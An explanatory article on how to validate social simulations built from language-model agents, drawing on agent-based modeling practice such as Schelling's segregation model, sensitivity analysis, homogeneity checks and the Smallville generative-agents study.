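# Validating Social Simulations Built from Language-Model Agents with Methods from Agent-Based Modeling

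## What are language-model social simulations, and what does it mean to validate one?

A language-model social simulation is a computer program in which several agents interact, and each agent chooses what to say or do by querying a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agents may stand for voters, shoppers or the users of a social network. Social scientists run these programs to study how people behave in groups, and AI researchers also run them to study how AI agents do. The method descends from agent-based modeling, which simulates a society as many individual agents that follow explicit rules and whose interactions produce collective patterns. Agent-based modelers have long argued over when to trust such a simulation. They use the word "validation" for checking that a simulation represents its target well enough for its stated purpose.

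### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known agent-based model comes from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971). Schelling, an economist, wanted to know how much racial separation in American housing could arise from individual choices alone, without organized discrimination or differences in income. He worked the model out by hand and told readers they could repeat it with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

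The board has 13 rows and 16 columns, or 208 squares. Schelling placed 138 counters on it at random, some stars and some zeros, and left 70 squares empty. A counter's neighbors are the counters in the eight squares around it. A counter stays where it is if at least half of its neighbors are of its own type. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where this condition holds. For example, a star with six neighbors moves if only two of them are stars, but stays if three are. Each move changes the neighbors of counters around both the old square and the new one, so some that met the condition may now fail it and have to move too. The game ends when every counter meets the condition.

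At the start, an average of 53% of a zero's neighbors and 46% of a star's were of its own type, about what chance would give, and 43 counters fell short of the threshold. By the end of one run, those averages had risen to five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars. The rule does not require this much segregation. A regular checkerboard would satisfy it by giving every counter exactly half, but moving counters one at a time does not lead there. Schelling also ran the same starting board with two orders of moving, one from the upper left corner and one from the center outward. The clusters landed in different places and one board was more fragmented, but both were plainly segregated.

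### Replacing the rule with a language model

Schelling's rule takes a few lines of code to count an agent's similar neighbors, divide by the total number of neighbors, and compare the result with a threshold. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) took a standard Python version and had a language model do the counting for one agent. They gave every agent in one group the sentence "Sky is beautiful" and every agent in the other "Fire is beautiful." In the prompt, they told the model-driven agent that it belonged to the blue team and liked whatever is blue (or the same for red), listed its neighbors' sentences, and asked it to call one of two functions for each neighbor. One function added to the count of similar neighbors and the other to the count of different ones. The program executed the calls and then applied the usual threshold.

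That language model could only sort neighbors, but most language-model simulations let the model choose each agent's action. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) built one such simulation for *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. It simulates social media with 100 agents on a fixed network over 15 rounds, and it gives a fair idea of how a turn works.

The turn begins when the program activates an agent and assembles a prompt for it. The prompt includes a persona, which describes who the agent is. In this simulation, each agent also has a fixed stance, scored from −2 to 2. The prompt also includes a record of recent rounds, which is the agent's only memory because a language model retains nothing between calls. Finally, the prompt describes the agent's situation, which consists of recent posts by its neighbors on the network and the actions it may take (post, repost, reply or stay silent).

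The program sends all this to the base model, the language model that generates the agents' behavior. A parser, which is ordinary code, turns the model's answer into an action by finding which option it names and, for a reply or repost, which post it targets. The designer must decide in advance whether the program asks again or counts the agent as silent if the answer fits none of the options. The program then carries out the action. A new post appears in the prompts of neighboring agents, and their replies appear in the first agent's prompt a round later.

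Designers could make nearly all of these choices differently. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical simulation of the Reddit forum r/vegan, meant to show whether a new moderation rule would change how toxic the conversations get. A user's persona could be the username alone. It could also include the other forums where the user is active, or those forums plus the user's recent posts and moderation history. Agents could act one after another or all at once, and Sen and colleagues treat this as the most crucial choice in running a simulation, because early actions shape later ones. They suggest randomizing the order and repeating the run.

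### Verification and validation

Modelers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that the program does what its designer specified. Blando and colleagues did some of this before their full experiment by testing four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of openly downloadable language models, on short messages whose correct classification they knew. In one test, the model was given the role of a red-team agent and a message saying that the sky is beautiful and the fire is not. The correct answer was "different," but the two smallest models answered "similar" in all three attempts. Given a list of three neighbors, the second-smallest model never completed a usable answer. The two larger models passed every test, but an agent in the actual simulation can have eight neighbors, more than any test included.

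The full experiment then compared the original program with the modified one. In both, the share of agents meeting their threshold rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0 within 60 steps, and statistical tests found no difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the roughly 320 agents used a language model. That agent accounts for about 0.003 of the share, while the confidence intervals were up to 0.1 wide, so the comparison could have detected little other than a failure that spread to many other agents.

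Those tests were possible because sorting sky from fire has a right answer. No one has specified a right answer for when a language model decides whether a retired teacher replies to an angry post. Verification can then check only the surrounding code, such as whether the correct persona reached the prompt and whether the parser read the reply properly. The model's decisions have to be assessed through validation.

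A program can pass verification and still misrepresent its target. The usual standard for validity comes from the simulation methodologist Robert Sargent, whom Larooij and Törnberg quote in their 2025 review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. A model has operational validity when its output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" within the range of conditions where people will use it. How realistic a model must be therefore depends on its purpose. Schelling's segregation model can show that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation without including rents, schools or landlords, but it would need all of them to forecast segregation in Chicago.

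The range of conditions matters as much as the purpose. *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (2010) points to earlier work showing that the large clusters on Schelling's small boards do not form in cities of realistic size, although many researchers had assumed they would. It also describes a continuing dispute among demographers over whether such models reflect actual segregation at all.

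Validation methods can be external or internal, and either kind can be subjective or objective. External validation compares the simulation with something outside it, such as survey data or the judgment of people who know the setting. Internal validation examines the model's own behavior, for instance whether its result holds when the designer changes a parameter. A method is subjective if it relies on a person's assessment and objective if it relies on a statistical comparison. Asking Reddit moderators whether simulated arguments sound realistic is external and subjective. Comparing the share of simulated users who reply with the share in the site's logs is external and objective. Rerunning the program with a longer memory and measuring the change is internal and objective, and reading through one agent's decisions to check whether they are consistent is internal and subjective.

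### What the simulation is for

Operational validity depends on purpose, so a program that is good enough for one use can be useless for another. Three purposes come up often in this literature.

Some researchers want to explore what might happen. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think language models are already fit for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, also see practical value in interactive simulations and in serious games, which are built for training or consultation. To validate a simulation for exploration, researchers mainly need to show that it can produce a wide enough range of outcomes. Taillandier and colleagues warn that developers train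 language models to be agreeable and harmless, and that agents built on them may refuse to act out conflict. A researcher exploring how a community radicalizes could then miss the bad outcomes altogether.

Other researchers want to explain or predict human behavior, which requires evidence from humans. A good match with that evidence can still mislead. *Bias Cascade* (2026) notes that most evaluations check whether simulated answers have the same distribution as real ones and treat this as a sign that the simulation will also get causes right. But a simulated town might support a new tax in the correct proportion and still react wrongly to a campaign against it. *Bias Cascade* cites work in which choosing the base model or prompt by its error on individual answers did not consistently reduce the error in estimated treatment effects. A simulation can also predict behavior correctly without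 explaining it. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that correct predictions show only that outputs match observed outcomes, and that substituting simulated people for real ones requires showing that the simulation captures the process that produces those outcomes. Researchers have not agreed on how to show this. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe one common approach, "validate-then-simulate", in which the researcher finds that the language model resembles people in a related setting and then treats the two as interchangeable in the new one. How closely related the settings must be is still a matter of judgment.

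Other researchers study the AI agents themselves. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) places language-model residents in a variant of Schelling's city, where they move between blocks and post and "like" messages on a shared board. If the goal is to learn how such agents treat one another, researchers need to show that the agents would behave the same way outside the simulation, with real tools and real consequences. They don't need to show that the agents resemble human residents.

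The purposes of these simulations also change over time. Ye and colleagues list simulations that explain cooperation, test rules for content moderation, and inform public-health decisions. They see the field moving from claims about what might happen toward claims about why and when it will. Evidence that was adequate for the earlier claims is not enough to support these stronger ones.

### Why agent-based models were already hard to validate

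Agent-based modelers faced most of these problems before language models existed. One is the number of assumptions a modeler can vary. Schelling named five for a version of the model in which the counters stand in a line: neighborhood size, the required share of similar neighbors, the ratio of stars to zeros (the two types of counter), the rules of movement and the starting arrangement. Trying five values of each means 3,125 configurations. Blando and colleagues needed about 2 seconds for 20 runs of the rule-based program and 8,917 seconds for 20 runs with one language-model agent. At those speeds, running every configuration 20 times would take under two hours with rules alone and more than ten months with the single language-model agent. A faster server would shorten that, but most language-model simulations have many more such agents.

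With so many settings to adjust, a modeler can often get the desired result from a poor theory. Larooij and Törnberg recall John von Neumann's joke that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant. They also report that modelers often chose rules for agents that seemed sensible but had no clear link to data or existing social theory.

A harder problem is that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Schelling warned in 1971 that we usually cannot infer people's motives from aggregate patterns. *SocioVerse2* (2026) provides a recent example. It simulates residential moves on real census geography and measures separation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly. Between Black and White residents, agents following a threshold rule ended at 0.875, agents maximizing a utility formula at 0.839, and language-model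 agents at 0.78. *SocioVerse2* makes a reasonable case that the language-model agents came closest to the real figures across several pairs of groups. Still, all three processes produced a heavily segregated city. Discriminatory lending and organized exclusion, which Schelling left out, would do so too. The language-model agents also give reasons. One simulated White family mentions having too few White neighbors and a high safety score that partly makes up for it. Such reasons can suggest hypotheses, but they are more output from the same base model and do not establish what caused the move.

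Few independent checks existed either. Modelers built each model for its own question, which made results hard to compare. Larooij and Törnberg describe a replication crisis in which researchers could almost never reproduce published models and traced some findings to software bugs. Rule-based models did at least have rules that a skeptic could read and change. By contrast, *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) points out that it is difficult to trace why a language-model agent made a given decision.

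### Promising method or premature expansion?

Anthis and colleagues make the best-known case for optimism. They cite a test in which GPT-4 predicted how much each treatment changed people's responses in 70 experiments on representative American samples. GPT-4 scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, while laypeople scored 84% and two earlier GPT-3 models scored −9% and 25%. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and used each transcript to simulate that person. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

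They acknowledge the failures. In one game, a player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always pick 19 or 20. Anthis and colleagues group such problems into five types: too little diversity, bias in portraying particular groups, sycophancy toward the user, "alienness" (humanlike results from unhumanlike mechanisms) and poor generalization to new settings. They consider all five tractable and propose work on each. For example, richer prompts based on interviews might restore diversity, and asking a model to predict as an expert, instead of the usual prompt to play a person, might reduce sycophancy. They would postpone complete studies without human subjects until there has been more validation.

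Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, also an ICML position paper, which focuses on simulations where many agents interact over multiple turns. They argue that methods for evaluating these simulations are sparse, inconsistent and rarely shared across disciplines, even as the simulations spread into policy analysis and epidemiology. They want the field to stop expanding and consolidate around shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluation procedures. Members of the same group, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), report in *The Silicon Society Cookbook* that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on March 31, 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Search hits are a crude count, but the field is clearly growing.

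Other reviewers find the same weakness. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, complain that researchers often present a few selected transcripts as proof of realism and seldom measure how much results vary between runs. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies, most of which checked whether simulated averages matched human ones. Fewer checked the spread, and those that did typically found less diversity among simulated agents than among people.

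The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Anthis and colleagues also call for repeated evaluation and for publishing predictions before the human data come in. They disagree about what may go ahead in the meantime. Much of the strongest evidence that simulations are promising comes from simulated people who answer alone. It is weak evidence about networks in which one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's prompt, which are the kind of simulation that worries Puelma Touzel and colleagues. The optimists seem right about pilot studies that a human experiment will follow, because the experiment will expose a bad guess before it does much harm. The case for consolidating first is much stronger when a health agency plans to act on the output directly.

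Agent-based modeling has five practices that could supply part of the missing standard. A simulation has face validity if its behavior looks reasonable to informed people. In docking, a modeler adjusts two different models to equivalent conditions and tests whether they produce the same results. In replication, someone else rebuilds a published simulation, ideally from a description in a standard format such as the ODD protocol, and checks whether it produces the original results. Sensitivity analysis changes one or more inputs or design choices and measures how much the results change. Pattern-oriented modeling judges a model by whether it reproduces several observed patterns at once, at different scales, which is much less likely to happen by chance than matching one.

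## How can these simulations fail in ways that rule-based ones do not?

Agent-based modelers distinguish errors from artifacts. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines an error as a mismatch between what developers think their model is and what it is. For example, a programmer might mean to update every agent in each round but write a loop that skips some. An artifact is a result that developers credit to one assumption when it comes from another that they thought was unimportant. Artifacts can appear even when the program works as intended.

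Galán and colleagues use the term "accessory assumptions" for the unimportant assumptions that a model needs only in order to run. In Schelling's segregation model, the preference for similar neighbors is a core assumption, while the square grid is accessory, because the counters have to be placed somewhere. Galán and colleagues give the example of a modeler who believes that the shape of the cells makes no difference and gets a significant result with square cells. The result disappears with hexagonal cells because the squares had caused it.

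Verification can find errors but not artifacts, because a program with an artifact still matches its specification. Sensitivity analysis can expose an artifact, but only if someone suspects the accessory assumption behind it and changes that assumption.

### What comes with a trained model

In a rule-based simulation, a patient reader can find the accessory assumptions in the code, though some are obscure. For example, Galán and colleagues note that a computer usually calculates 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly less than zero because of how it stores decimals. An agent whose rule compares the result with zero could then do the wrong thing, but a programmer who knows about the problem can fix it.

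Nobody can read a language model the way they can read the rules of a rule-based simulation. Larooij and Törnberg point out that even the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A researcher studying rumors who picks a base model to write the agents' messages also brings in everything the model learned in training. The base model is then one very large accessory assumption whose contents nobody has listed.

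Using language models as agents makes at least seven failures possible or much more likely: recall, experiment recognition, steering, sensitivity to surface form, homogeneity, assistant-like conduct, and dependence on a base model that changes or disappears.

Recall means that the base model reproduces a published result from its training data. Language models are trained on scientific papers and textbooks, so the training data of a model playing 100 residents who choose where to live probably describes Schelling's segregation result many times. If the simulated city segregates, the pattern may come from the residents' interaction or from the model's recall of that result. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the two can look alike.

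Even without remembering an experiment's result, agents can infer what kind of study they are in and act as its theory predicts, or as its designer seems to want. A classic case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A prompt that offers a choice between "cooperate" and "defect" resembles many written discussions of the game, and a model can imitate those discussions without weighing the payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) therefore named the two moves GREEN and BROWN in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*.

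Steering occurs when the prompt dictates behavior that the designer then reports as a discovery. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent told to distrust outsiders will usually distrust them, and a finding that the whole village became suspicious is worth little. Rules dictate behavior too, but it is easier to see how much the interaction adds to them. In Schelling's segregation model, agents moved unless at least half their neighbors were like them, and they ended up with about four-fifths on average. With a page of persona text, it is much harder to separate what the designer put in from what the interaction added.

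Surface-form sensitivity means that results change when a designer words or formats the same content differently. A rule-based agent behaves the same whether a programmer writes its threshold as 0.5 or 0.50. But a language model computes its reply from the exact sequence of words and symbols in the prompt, so "a retired teacher of 67" and "Age: 67. Job: teacher (retired)" are different inputs and may get different replies. Each reply can then enter other agents' prompts, where a small difference may grow. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that persona wording, or the way a program shortens old memories, can dominate the results unnoticed.

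### Homogeneity

Homogeneity means that agents vary less than the people they represent. One base model usually produces every agent in a simulation, and the agents differ only in their prompts. People also differ for many reasons that are not included in any persona.

Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models drift toward an "average persona" because they are trained to predict text, and most text is mainstream. This can't fully explain the drift, because a perfect predictor would give an unusual opinion its true, small probability, and in a large enough population the opinion would turn up about as often as it does among people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues point to the later stage of training that turns the text predictor into a helpful assistant, which may compress varied preferences into a narrower set of likely responses.

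They measured the effect directly in their own experiment by rebuilding a large study in which people had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors on a network. In each pairing, two cooperators got 7 points each, two defectors got 0, and a defector facing a cooperator got 10 while the cooperator got 0. One network was regular, with 625 players who each had four neighbors. The other was uneven, with 604 players who each had between 2 and 16. Players either kept the same neighbors throughout or got new ones every round. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in parentheses.

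| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, same neighbors | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Regular, new neighbors each round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven, same neighbors | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Uneven, new neighbors each round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

The agents' averages are within 0.1 of the human ones in every row, and their cooperation also fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. But the agents' spread is far too small in three of the four rows. On the regular network with changing neighbors, their standard deviation is less than a quarter of the human one, so their variance (its square) is about a twentieth. The exception is the uneven network with fixed neighbors, where some agents had many neighbors and others few for the whole game. These differences in position may have produced variation that the agents' similar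 dispositions did not.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the language-model agents with a deliberately crude baseline, a population of coin-flippers who all cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average. On the regular network with changing neighbors, the coin-flippers came closer to the human distribution than the agents did, at a distance of 0.125 against 0.136. They were also closer on the uneven network with fixed neighbors, but not on the uneven network with changing neighbors. Starting with the right average gave the coin-flippers a slight advantage, but a simulation of human variety should still beat them easily. Varying the model's randomness setting between agents didn't widen their distribution on the regular network, and a second base model also produced too narrow a distribution.

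Other papers from 2026 also report that agents vary less than people. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates how trust and social ties develop, found that its agents' responses varied a twentieth as much as humans'. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports variability 20 to 300 times smaller than people's, even though the sizes of its main simulated effects correlated at 0.915 with human results. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), agents running a supply chain reproduced the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a firm is from the final customer, but their orders varied much less than those of people in comparable experiments. The tasks differ too much for an average of these results to be meaningful.

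Giving agents more varied personas doesn't guarantee more varied behavior. Wu and colleagues describe an evacuation simulation in which personas produced differences between groups, but individual agents still took surprisingly similar paths. Personas are also skewed when the base model writes them. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models invent characters. Professionals hold 10.4% of the world's jobs but made up 26.6% to 62.2% of the characters, depending on the model. Farming, fishing, forestry and unskilled work account for 40.2% of jobs but at most 6.4% of any model's characters.

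Many published studies could not have detected any of this. Of the 21 that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared their simulation with some kind of human evidence. All 14 compared averages, but only nine examined variance. Seven of the nine found less variance than among people, and none of the nine claimed a match. Three of those seven had matched the human average, so they would have seemed successful if judged on averages alone.

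In the review, Wu and colleagues also graded how much each study's question depended on diversity. Nine studies had questions that depended heavily on it, such as how opinions polarize, and only four of these checked both the average and the variance. Wu and colleagues did the grading themselves, and they chose well-known papers, so the counts may not hold for the whole field.

An earlier experiment by members of the same team shows that a matching average can conceal differences in the distribution of choices. In the game, players pick a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the group's average, so someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33. GPT-4 reproduced the human peaks at 33, 50 and 66 but picked the numbers between them much less often than people do.

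### Two crowds with the same average

A lack of variety among agents doesn't invalidate every simulation. Schelling's counters all followed the same threshold, and they still segregated. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the research question would still make sense if every agent behaved like the average person. Some questions about collective action would not make sense under that assumption.

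*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The same model works for a protest. If 51 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50, the person with threshold 0 starts chanting, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 51 have joined. In a second crowd of 51, everyone has a threshold of 25. The average threshold is 25 in both crowds, but no one in the second will go first, so no protest starts.

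Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, with an average of 25% of the crowd. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

because the people taking part at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the current turnout has reached. The protest stops growing when r = F(r). With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 5% of the crowd will start without any company. Turnout then climbs to 9%, 14%, 23%, 46%, 92% and finally almost everyone. With a standard deviation of 10, fewer than 1% start and the protest stalls there. Granovetter found that the switch comes at about 12.2. Just below it, about six people in 100 join, and just above it nearly all of them do.

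So if the real standard deviation is 15, a simulation with the right average but two-thirds of the human spread will predict calm in a city that is about to have a mass protest. Asking the agents how many others they would wait for and averaging their answers won't reveal the problem. If the real spread is well past the point where turnout jumps, agents with too little variety may instead protest too much, because more spread then lowers turnout by adding people whose thresholds no crowd could meet.

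A simulation can match both the average and the standard deviation of people's thresholds and still get the crowd's behavior wrong. If one person's threshold in the first crowd of 51 rises from 1 to 2, the average and standard deviation hardly change, but nobody joins the person who starts chanting.

### Assistant-like conduct

Assistant-like conduct is the politeness, caution and agreeableness of a trained assistant, carried over into roles where it doesn't belong.

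Bian and colleagues found that chatroom messages simulated with GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models were more positive than messages from human conversations and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. They scored the emotional tone of nearly 179,000 simulated messages and about 320,000 human ones. In a further test with one small Llama model and up to 32 participants, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, wrote less positive messages than the rest, and o3 matched people's tone on one of the two human datasets. The human conversations came from paid strangers making small talk or discussing set topics. Political forums are usually less friendly, so the gap in tone between a simulated forum and a real one could be larger.

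To look for a cause, Bian and colleagues examined two widely used datasets of human preferences between model responses, the kind of data developers use to train assistants. The preferred responses were more positive on average than the rejected ones. This is consistent with preference training making models more positive, but they call the link correlational because they did not train models with and without such data.

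Agents also have trouble being selfish. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, and had language models deduct points for anything out of character. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty starts with ordinary self-interest, not cruelty. Models asked to be manipulative often turned openly aggressive instead. Playing fictional characters for other language models to score is different from social simulation, and the models tested are a year old. The finding is still relevant because self-interest drives most of the dilemmas that social scientists simulate.

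*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a pilot study that comes closer to such dilemmas, in which agents decided how much to extract. None of the 540 agents adopted a plan to take the maximum, although for 141 of them high extraction was the only way to stay solvent and would have left nobody else worse off. Between 22% and 32% of the agents facing that survival constraint went bankrupt. They may have followed the cooperative tone of the description and ignored the payoffs, but the pilot can't rule out other explanations, and it did not vary the agents' personas.

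In the network game described above, language-model agents cooperated less than the human players in three of the four conditions, so they are not simply nicer than people. How politely agents talk is separate from how generously they play, and a designer who corrects for one may make the other worse.

### A base model that changes or disappears

How cooperative agents are depends heavily on their base model. Wu and colleagues collected conflicting findings. In one study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating well beyond human levels, while Llama 2's successor, Llama 3, was markedly more exploitative. In another study, models defected permanently after being betrayed. Differences in the games and prompts may explain some of the conflict.

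Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues removed those differences by running nine models through the same game on the same regular network, and still got very different levels of cooperation. Versions of the Llama models with altered alignment training also behaved differently from the originals. They conclude that the choice of model is "a substantive modeling assumption, not a technical detail." They used Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average came closest to the human data, so the good match on averages partly reflects that selection.

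A simulation that calls a company's language model over the internet can be repeated only as long as the company keeps that model running, whereas readers can still repeat Schelling's model with pennies and nickels. The company may update the model under the same name, so that the same program gives different results, or withdraw it, so that no one outside the company can rerun the original. Wu and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers from April 2023 differed from those of July 2023. This difference shows that drift can happen within months, but it is little guide to how large the drift is in current models or in simulations where agents react to one another.

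Researchers can avoid both problems by downloading a model and running it on their own machines, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did. Anyone who keeps the same files can then run the same version. The model's faults are preserved too, and a finding that holds only for one version is still an artifact of it.

### What it takes to catch a failure

When a simulation passes a check, the pass is reassuring only to the extent that flawed simulations tend not to pass. A check catches a failure only if a simulation with that failure is much less likely to pass than a sound one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this exact:

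P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) / [P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 simulations have a certain flaw and the other 100 are sound. If 95 of the flawed ones and 98 of the sound ones pass a check, a simulation that passes has a 95/193, or 49%, chance of being flawed, only one point lower than before the check. If a stricter check passes 30 of the flawed ones and 80 of the sound ones, that chance falls to 30/110, or 27%, but the check also rejects 20 sound simulations.

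When nearly all simulations pass a check, passing it is almost no evidence that a simulation is sound, but failing it can still be informative. In the first example, five of the seven simulations that fail are flawed.

The pass rates depend on the check and the failure being tested for. Comparing averages may well expose agents that are far too generous, but it is nearly useless for detecting homogeneity, because a population with hardly any variety can still have the right average. Comparing standard deviations would do much better. How much a second pass adds depends on whether the checks are independent. If two independent checks each had the stricter pair of rates, passing both would cut the chance of a flaw to about 12%, but the chance would stay at 27% if whatever let a flawed simulation through the first check also let it through the second.

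## How much does it prove that a simulation looks realistic?

Modelers usually check face validity early, since they need only a first version of the program and someone who knows the subject to look at it. The check is good at finding gross errors, such as customers who walk into a shop after it has closed. It is much weaker evidence that a simulation is sound, and language models have weakened it further because they produce reasonable-looking behavior even when something is wrong.

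### Judging a simulation by eye

Experts can review a simulation model before it runs. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) describes experts examining the flowchart or equations to judge whether the logic is right. Once the program runs, they review its output, since they usually know in which direction a result should move and often roughly how far. Modelers also watch animations, such as parts moving through a factory, but they usually see only a short stretch of simulated time and can miss behavior outside it.

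Another technique is to follow one agent through its trace, the record of everything that happened to it. *Using Process Mining for Face Validity Assessment in Agent-based Simulation Models* (Bemthuis, Govers and Lazarova-Molnar, 2024) does this with a version of Schelling's segregation model. One agent had two neighbors, only one of them from its own group, and was unhappy, so it moved. Its only neighbor in the new place was from its own group, and it was happy. Then newcomers arrived, leaving it with one similar neighbor out of four, and it moved again. Bemthuis and colleagues count this in favor of the model's face validity because it fits Schelling's account. But they compare the agent's behavior with Schelling's rule, not with that of real households, so the test mostly verifies that the program implements the rule.

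They also asked an expert to look over general trends and extreme values. The segregation level reached 0.99 with 30% of the squares occupied, but only 0.28 with 99% occupied, and in the latter case nearly all the agents were still moving when the run ended. A nearly full board leaves unhappy agents with almost nowhere better to go, which would explain a result that at first looks like a bug. Looking at the output is a good way to find such oddities, but someone still has to work out whether each one is an error.

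In a Turing test, people who know the real system try to tell its records from the simulation's. If the test is short, they can fail even when they can partly tell the records apart. Suppose a judge sees 20 pairs of real and simulated records and has a 65% chance of picking the real one each time. By the usual statistical standard, the judge needs 15 correct answers to show more than luck, and will fall short about three times in four. A short test can therefore leave a high probability of accepting an invalid model, which Sargent calls the "model user's risk" and insists on keeping small.

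A lecture from TU Delft's *Validation and model use* warns that experts may understand what has happened but not what could happen, and that they often make assumptions about how a model works. Modelers may also pick experts who already agree with the results. One remedy is to use several methods together. For example, *Validating Agent Based Social Systems Models* (Bharathy and Silverman, 2010) combines face validation with formal tests.

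### Smallville

The best-known language-model simulation relies heavily on how believable it looks. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built Smallville, a village of 25 agents in the style of the computer game The Sims. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, generated the agents' behavior. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and knows some of the neighbors.

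Two days of village life would not fit into one prompt, so the program had to select what to include from each agent's past. It saved everything the agent did or observed as a list of sentences, and scored each sentence on how recently the program had retrieved it, how important the language model had rated it from 1 to 10, and how close its meaning was to the current situation. The program rescaled each score to between 0 and 1, added the three together, and put the sentences with the highest totals into the prompt.

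The second component was reflection. Two or three times per simulated day, the program prompted the model to list questions that an agent's 100 latest memories could answer and to draw conclusions from them, then stored the conclusions as new memories. When asked whom it would like to spend an hour with, the agent Klaus named Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor it often passed but barely knew, if it had no reflections to draw on. With reflections, it chose Maria, who shared its interest in research.

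The third component was planning. The model outlined an agent's day in five to eight parts, then broke each part into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When the model was prompted only for what Klaus should do at a given moment, without a plan, each action it chose was plausible on its own, but it had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

After two simulated days, Park and colleagues asked the agents 25 questions covering self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections. They asked the same questions of ablated versions, which lacked access to one or more kinds of memory. For a human comparison, one crowdworker per agent watched a replay of that agent's two days and answered in character. Then 100 other people each watched a replay of one agent and ranked the answers by how believable they were. Park and colleagues turned the rankings into scores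 with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full version | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Park and colleagues describe the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much the answers varied. More raters would shrink it and so widen the gap in standard deviations without making any agent more believable. If Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings still imply large margins, with the best version beating the worst in about 93% of comparisons and the crowdworkers in about 88%.

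The ablations also show that raters noticed a flaw planted on purpose, in this case by removing a component. For instance, the agent Abigail denied knowing an acquaintance when it lacked its memories, and raters could see from the memory record that this was wrong, so the test could catch forgetfulness. Park and colleagues didn't plant other kinds of flaw, so the ratings don't show whether raters would notice them. Because each rater watched only one agent, 25 agents with nearly the same personality might have scored just as well.

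Raters found the crowdworkers' answers less believable than those from three of the four language-model versions, and not significantly more believable than those from the version with no memory. This shows that an answer can seem more believable without being more like what a person would write. It doesn't show that the agents were more human than people, because the crowdworkers weren't experts and were imitating a simulated character.

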